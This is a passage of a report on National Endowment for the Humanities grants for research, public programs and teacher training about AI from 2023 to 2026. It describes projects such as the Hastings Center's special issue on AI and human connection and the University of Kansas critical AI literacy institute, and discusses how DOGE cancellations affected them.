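The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in Garrison, New York, received $199,738 in August 2025. Athmeya Jayaram directs the project, and the planned result is a co-edited special journal issue on AI and human connection in relation to health care, according to NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, August 2025* (2025). The mass cancellation did not affect the project, because the NEH made the award four months later.

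Generative AI now does some of the work that used to bring patients into contact with people. It can take notes during an appointment, which lets the doctor look at the patient instead of a screen. Whether patients get more attention also depends on the hospital, which could use the time saved to book more appointments.

AI can also draft a doctor's reply to a worried patient. The draft may be kinder than what a tired doctor would have written, but the patient may think the doctor chose the words when the doctor only skimmed them. Telling patients about the AI would remove the deception but might also make the reply less comforting.

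Companionship is harder. A good chatbot could replace much of human connection if that connection matters only because it makes a patient feel less alone, but a chatbot without feelings cannot replace it if it matters because another person actually cares, however much better the patient feels. Someone who holds the second view could still recommend a chatbot to a patient who would otherwise have nobody. But a hospital that has a cheap chatbot may then see less reason to provide a person.

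The title, *Generative AI and the Future of Human Connection*, leaves these questions open. A special issue suits them because its editors can publish authors who disagree.

### Other team projects

Five more awards paid for team research or meetings on AI and algorithms.

| Institution and directors | Award | Sum | Subject | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University: Edward Kang, Juana Becerra Sandoval | Dangers and Opportunities, April 2024 | $149,991 | Machine listening | Case studies, speaker series, journal issue, conference tutorial |
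| Arizona State University: Sarah Florini, Erica O'Neil, Elizabeth Grumbach | Dangers and Opportunities, August 2023 | $89,906 | TikTok creators' theories of its algorithm | Ethnographic study |
| University of Puget Sound: Ariela Tubert, Justin Tiehen | Dangers and Opportunities, August 2023 | $147,840 | Existential philosophy and AI | Co-authored book |
| University of Pennsylvania | Trans-Atlantic Platform, August 2024 | $200,000 | Large corporations and AI regulation | Comparison of three countries |
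| University of San Diego: Darby Vickers | Collaborative Research, August 2025 | $50,000 | AI that benefits disabled people | Conference |

The cancellations very probably included Pennsylvania's Trans-Atlantic grant too. It is less certain that they included the two awards from 2023. A two-year project that began in autumn 2023 would still have been open in April 2025, but a one-year project would have finished. San Diego's award came after the cancellations.

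Machine listening is the automatic analysis of sound, for example to transcribe speech, identify a speaker or detect a gunshot. Kang and Becerra Sandoval planned to examine its history, its social, economic and political effects, and what people can really learn from such systems. It is easy to check a transcript against a recording, but much less clear what would count as a correct answer when a company claims its software can judge a job applicant's honesty by voice.

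The Arizona State team studied "folk theories", the explanations that people without inside knowledge develop for how an algorithm works. A TikTok creator whose video gets few views may blame a certain word and stop using it. Even a false theory can change what thousands of people say. NEH described the project as comparing these theories with academic ones. Creators post constantly and see what happens, which gives them an advantage over many academics, but they rarely run controlled tests. Prisoners in Pennsylvania are in a similar position with PACT, though they have far more at stake and fewer chances to experiment.

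In *Robot Existentialism*, Tubert and Tiehen planned to use existential philosophy to examine AI and the limits of rationality. Existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre held that people have no fixed purpose and must choose what to value. An AI system starts with goals from its developers, so it is a useful test of whether a being made for a purpose could choose its own.

The Pennsylvania researchers joined a multinational team that is comparing the role of large corporations in developing, deploying and regulating AI in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Corporations are regulated, but they also lobby over the rules and employ many of the people who understand the technology. Comparing three countries can help show whether this influence comes from the technology or from American politics. NEH made the award through the Trans-Atlantic Platform, a group of 11 research funders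 in the Americas, Europe and South Africa. If DOGE cancelled the award, the other countries' researchers could probably continue with money from their own funders, but without the American part of the comparison.

Vickers's conference at San Diego, *Focusing Policy for Good*, has a more optimistic subject than most of the other projects. Captioning software can help a deaf student follow a lecture, and image description can help a blind person read a menu. But a hiring system that expects ordinary speech or eye contact may reject the same people. Although the title sounds close to the policy work that the NEH excludes, the agency presumably accepted the conference as a scholarly meeting about what counts as a benefit.

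### Public programs and recent awards

Apart from the Connecticut podcast, most public programs on AI have been part of research awards, such as New York University's speaker series and Adam Diller's events on the Google data center. The larger research centers also planned public programs, including three workshops at the University of California, Davis.

In August 2025, two of the 15 Collaborative Research awards, to the Hastings Center and San Diego, funded the study of AI and totaled $249,738. Two others, to Georgia Tech and Brown University, totaled $499,920 and funded the use of machine learning or AI as a tool for research on ancient buildings and Jewish texts.

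None of the seven Collaborative Research awards of July 2026 is about AI. They fund work on subjects such as a cemetery near Athens, an Egyptian king's funerary boats and the autograph albums of Jewish girls and women during the Holocaust. As with the Summer Stipends, the absence of AI may be due to chance. At the August 2025 rate, more than a third of seven-award rounds would include no study of AI.

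The July 2026 list has no exhibition or other public program on AI either. The closest project is a $75,000 award to Canterbury Shaker Village in New Hampshire to plan exhibitions on 200 years of Shaker business and technological innovation.

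## Teaching about AI

Since 2024 the NEH has made at least six awards for teaching about AI, worth $939,902 in total. Almost all of this money is for training instructors. An instructor who learns how a chatbot works can pass that on to a hundred or more students a year, so the training is a cheap way to reach students if instructors change their classes as a result. A seventh award funded a study of new teachers.

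| Recipient | Award | Sum | Participants | Did DOGE cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Connecticut State University | Spotlight on Humanities in Higher Education, April 2024 | $25,000 | 20 faculty members at five colleges | Probably |
| California State University, Dominguez Hills | Dangers and Opportunities, April 2024 | $144,151 | Beginning teachers, as subjects of a study | Very probably |
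| University of Kansas | Institutes for Advanced Topics in the Digital Humanities, August 2024 | $218,732 | School and college teachers | Yes |
| University of California, Berkeley | Institutes for Higher Education Faculty, August 2025 | $198,512 | 25 college faculty members | No (later award) |
| Digital Citizenship Foundation | Institutes for K–12 Educators, August 2025 | $200,000 | 25 school educators | No (later award) |
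| University of Central Florida | Humanities Initiatives, January 2026 | $147,675 | Humanities faculty and graduate students | No (later award) |
| West Virginia University | Humanities Initiatives, January 2026 | $149,983 | Liberal arts faculty | No (later award) |

### AI literacy at the University of Kansas

Kathryn Conrad and Sean Kamperman, English professors at the University of Kansas, planned a week-long institute for June 2025 with the National Humanities Center, a research institute in North Carolina. Teachers from schools, community colleges and universities would study together. Kamperman explained in the University of Kansas's *KU English professors awarded NEH grant for 2025 AI, digital literacy institute* that most institutes take either schoolteachers or college instructors. College instructors often know little about how their new students learned to write, and schoolteachers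 are just as unsure what their students will meet in college.

In *Building Critical AI Literacy*, an article in *Thresholds in Education* (2025), Conrad and Kamperman contrast critical AI literacy with the usual kind, which teaches people to use AI tools and adds a little ethics, often limited to when a student may use AI and how to disclose it. Critical AI literacy also covers how the systems work, what they do well and badly, and the harm they cause, such as biased output, poorly paid labor and environmental damage. It starts with the question of whose interests a system serves, and leaves open whether a class should use it at all.

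The two approaches overlap, since one of the definitions Conrad and Kamperman criticize, from a 2022 literature review, already includes the ability to "critically reflect on AI applications". They differ mostly over what to teach first. People who learn to use a tool before they hear about its harms may already depend on it by then. But someone who has hardly used a chatbot will struggle to judge one. Conrad and Kamperman seem to accept this, since they want future institutes to teach more about how language models work, and their own participants spent many hours trying out AI tools.

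In the University of Kansas' *New guide helps educators build critical AI literacy*, Kamperman recommended AI for drafting rubrics and matching a lesson plan to state standards. He was more doubtful about AI that makes learning "frictionless", because struggling with a text is probably part of how students learn to write.

### Who attended and what they did

The project began with a one-day summit in June 2023. Many of the 35 teachers had hoped to learn how to detect AI writing, but the organizers considered detection tools unreliable and steered the teachers toward redesigning assignments. The teachers planned an exercise on Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, choosing whether to ignore AI, anticipate it or make it part of the work, but one afternoon was too short to rethink even a single assignment.

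The first week-long institute followed in June 2024, funded by the Hall Family Foundation and the William T. Kemper Foundation rather than the NEH. The NEH-funded institute of 2025 built on it. Conrad and Kamperman accepted 27 of 33 applicants, and 23 attended: 20 teachers, two librarians and an IT specialist. They came from middle schools, high schools, community colleges and universities in the region, according to the University of Kansas's *Professors collaborate with National Humanities Center*.

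Each day opened with a talk, on subjects including AI and literature, accessibility, the teaching of writing, and resistance to AI hype. In the first afternoon workshop, the teachers took the part of students and used AI to produce pieces of an essay on climate change. The exercise showed that AI could easily do a traditional assignment, but could also do it badly. The tools linked to sources that did not exist, and the prose was bland or stereotyped. Exercises like this date quickly as models improve and need regular revision, but the questions about labor and ownership should stay relevant longer.

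The next day the teachers tried Khanmigo and MagicSchool, two AI assistants made for schools. Many liked being able to produce quiz questions and lesson plans in seconds. They also asked who would benefit from the time saved. A teacher might spend it with struggling students, or a school short of money might give that teacher more classes.

The participants then worked in groups and produced five lessons:

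- A grammar lesson used AI-generated skits to teach the passive voice. MagicSchool's chat assistant, a unicorn named Raina, sometimes found passives where there were none, and the group made its unreliability part of the lesson.
- A biography exercise had students generate someone's life story with AI and look for the errors.
- A Shakespeare lesson compared AI paraphrases in different dialects. One of the tools was Latimer, an app whose makers want it to reflect Black and brown people's history and culture more accurately.
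- In a lesson on style, students generated a song in the manner of a particular singer and judged how close it came.
- A college lesson had students design chatbots that acted as friends or enemies. The group got the idea from noticing how relentlessly polite ChatGPT was.

They also drafted AI policies for classrooms, schools and districts. Two participants used theirs as the starting point for a policy blueprint for a local school district.

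Conrad and Kamperman relied on exit surveys and did not test what anyone had learned. The responses were enthusiastic, though a few participants wanted more time to absorb the material. Such surveys show that teachers valued the week, but not that they became better judges of AI, let alone that their students did. The district blueprint is better evidence that the institute had some effect afterward.

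Some people complained that so much attention to harm would discourage teachers from exploring what AI could do for them. Conrad and Kamperman replied that talking about AI is a chance to reconsider other technologies that schools take for granted. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a teacher deciding whether to use an AI tutor needs good evidence of its benefits as well as a list of its risks.

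### The cancelled institute of 2025

Conrad and Kamperman used the NEH's money to open the institute to teachers from across the country. Applications closed on 14 February 2025. The National Humanities Center's *AI and Digital Literacy 2025* offered successful applicants a stipend and a week of readings, discussions and workshops in which they could redesign their assignments and policies.

DOGE cancelled the award less than seven weeks after the deadline. The University of Kansas reported that the institute took place on its campus anyway. It is unclear who covered the cost. If the NEH reinstates the award, the university may be able to claim eligible expenses from that week.

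In July 2025 Conrad and Kamperman also helped run a similar institute in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The University of Tulsa and ConsumerAffairs, a company that publishes consumer reviews, funded it, according to the National Humanities Center's *Educator Summits and Institutes*. Private sponsors can therefore keep this kind of teaching going in some places, but Conrad and Kamperman worry that teachers whose schools offer no support will get their only training from companies that sell AI.

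Conrad and Kamperman shared slides for Kansas City-area educators under a license that allows noncommercial reuse. They also maintain an online collection called *Critical AI Literacy for Educators*, which Rowan University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Teaching* recommends to instructors. They planned to put the five lessons from 2024 on the National Humanities Center's website.

### Five colleges and the Modern Language Association

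Eastern Connecticut State University's award was about a ninth the size of the Kansas one. Weiss (2024) reported in *Grant to Eastern will support work on AI in the humanities* that Emily Todd, a dean at Eastern, led the project with Miriam Wallace, a dean at the University of Illinois Springfield. The other three colleges in the project were Evergreen State in Washington, Northern State in South Dakota and Mary Washington in Virginia. All five belong to the Council of Public Liberal Arts Colleges.

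Each college chose four humanities teachers, who received stipends of $550 each, for a total of $11,000, or 44 percent of the grant. The group planned to meet online every month and in person in May 2025, according to Evergreen State College's *New National Endowment for the Humanities Opportunity!*. The teachers would write whole courses, units or short modules on the good and bad sides of generative AI, according to Augusta Free Press' *University of Mary Washington joins four U.S. colleges in $25K NEH grant*.

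Evergreen State College tied AI literacy more closely to jobs than the Kansas project did. It invited its faculty to prepare graduates "practically, ethically, and critically" for a changing workplace. A student could leave such a course able to use AI skillfully and carefully. Conrad and Kamperman would also want the student to ask why employers expect people to use it.

The one-year grant was probably still active when DOGE sent its notices, because the final meeting was a month away. By then the colleges had probably done most of the planned work, so they had less to lose than Kansas. Eastern Connecticut State University, in *Eastern joins national initiative on teaching and learning with AI* (2026), listed the NEH grant among its early steps on AI and credited it with supporting new curricula. The university has since surveyed its faculty and held a colloquium on AI and the liberal arts.

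In August 2024, the NEH also announced a cooperative agreement with the Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature. In this type of award, the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The agreement was to fund a two-day meeting on how AI affects reading, writing and languages, but the announcement gave no sum or meeting date. A meeting of experts can influence far more courses than a single institute, but only if its conclusions reach people who did not attend. If the meeting took place before April 2025, the cancellations could have affected only the follow-up.

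### Beginning teachers and ChatGPT

In the remaining project of 2024, Cristina Stephany and Mike Karlin of California State University, Dominguez Hills, and Alohilani Okamura of the University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa planned an ethnographic study of beginning teachers in Los Angeles and Hawai‘i. Ethnographers usually spend time with people and interview them at length. The team wanted to know how these teachers thought ChatGPT would influence teaching in classrooms where students come from many cultures and speak many languages.

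The title, *Constructing the "I" in Artificial Intelligence*, points to the teachers' own cultural identity. A new teacher in Hawai‘i might ask ChatGPT for a story about a family dinner and get one that could have happened in any American suburb. A teacher who grew up nearby may notice at once what is missing, while a newcomer may give the story to students. AI literacy in this sense includes knowing students well enough to see when a fluent answer does not suit them, which a general course on chatbots cannot teach.

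Beginning teachers are a good group to study because they are still forming habits, but this also makes it hard to separate the effects of ChatGPT from the ordinary difficulties of a first job. Comparing two places helps show which attitudes are local. Researchers can use this design to explain how teachers reason about ChatGPT, but not to measure whether pupils learn more or less with it.

### Two institutes from August 2025

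The Berkeley institute, *Self-Knowledge for Humans and Artificial Systems*, is a two-week philosophy course for 25 college teachers. Alva Noë directs it with Christian Coseru and Evan Thompson. The teachers study how modern Western philosophy, Eastern philosophy and AI each treat self-knowledge, or knowledge of one's own mind.

People normally know that they are in pain or that they expect rain without observing themselves. A chatbot can also write about its own confidence or feelings, but it learned to do so from human text, so what it writes may have little to do with its internal workings. Buddhist philosophers complicate the comparison, since many deny that people have a lasting self to know. A teacher who has worked through these arguments will be better prepared when a student asks whether a chatbot means what it writes. This kind of AI literacy is narrow and doesn't cover grading or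 school policy, but it is less likely to become outdated.

The other institute, *From Abacus to Algorithms*, is a three-week program for kindergarten through high school educators on the civic implications of using technology in education. Emma Braaten and Carrie Rogers-Whitehead direct it for the Digital Citizenship Foundation in Vineyard, Utah. NEH's description does not mention AI, so the algorithms in the title may include much simpler software. The distinction may not matter much to a civics teacher. When a school buys a program that scans students' messages for signs of danger, parents and students can reasonably ask who chose it, what it records and how to challenge a mistake, whether or not it uses AI.

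Each institute costs about $8,000 per participant. A college could pay 14 teachers $550 each with that $8,000, as the five-college project did, but they would have to fit the work around their usual classes.

### Two universities in January 2026

The University of Central Florida and West Virginia University are training their own staff. In Florida, Anastasia Salter and Mel Stanfill have 24 months to build a "learning community" on the possibilities and challenges of generative AI, in which colleagues study the subject together over time. The group includes graduate students, many of whom will go on to teach elsewhere.

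Erin Carlson's 12-month project in West Virginia takes a broad view of AI literacy. Liberal arts faculty from several of the university's campuses study the social, ethical and technical aspects of AI. Conrad and Kamperman reject the idea that AI is a mere tool, so they might object to the first half of the project's title, *AI as a Tool, Humanities as a Lens*, though the second half is close to their own approach.

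NEH's descriptions of the four awards since August 2025 do not mention any test of what participants learn. A simple check at the two universities would be to compare assignments from the same courses before and after the training.

### Earlier and later aims

The NEH placed the Kansas and Connecticut awards within its AI initiative, which focused on democracy, privacy and civil rights. In January 2026, *NEH Announces $75.1 Million for 84 Humanities Projects* instead listed Central Florida's project among efforts to strengthen humanities teaching, next to a course on deep reading and another on religion in Vermont. Most of the announcement was about civics and the country's 250th anniversary.

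The projects themselves changed less. "Ethical AI" is still in West Virginia's title, and the five colleges were already teaching the positive side of AI in 2024. However, none of the four later descriptions mentions inclusion or cultural diversity. Earlier, the Kansas title had included the phrase "inclusive and empowering teaching practice", and the Dominguez Hills study was about culturally diverse classrooms. Applicants who knew how DOGE had searched for such words had good reason to avoid them, so the teaching may have changed less than the descriptions.

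The two AI projects in the January 2026 round received $297,658, about a quarter of the money for Humanities Initiatives but only 0.4 percent of the round's $75.1 million total. The University of Texas at Austin alone received $10 million to hire 16 faculty members and start majors in great books and in strategy and statecraft.

The July 2026 list has no education award on AI. It has no Humanities Initiatives or institutes on any subject, so proposals about AI did not lose to others in those programs. The Humanities Initiatives may be absent because of timing, since the NEH had funded eight six months earlier. The lack of institutes is more worrying for teachers. The NEH funded 27 institutes for schoolteachers and college faculty in August 2024, according to *NEH Announces $37.5 Million for 240 Humanities Projects Nationwide*, and 13 a year later.
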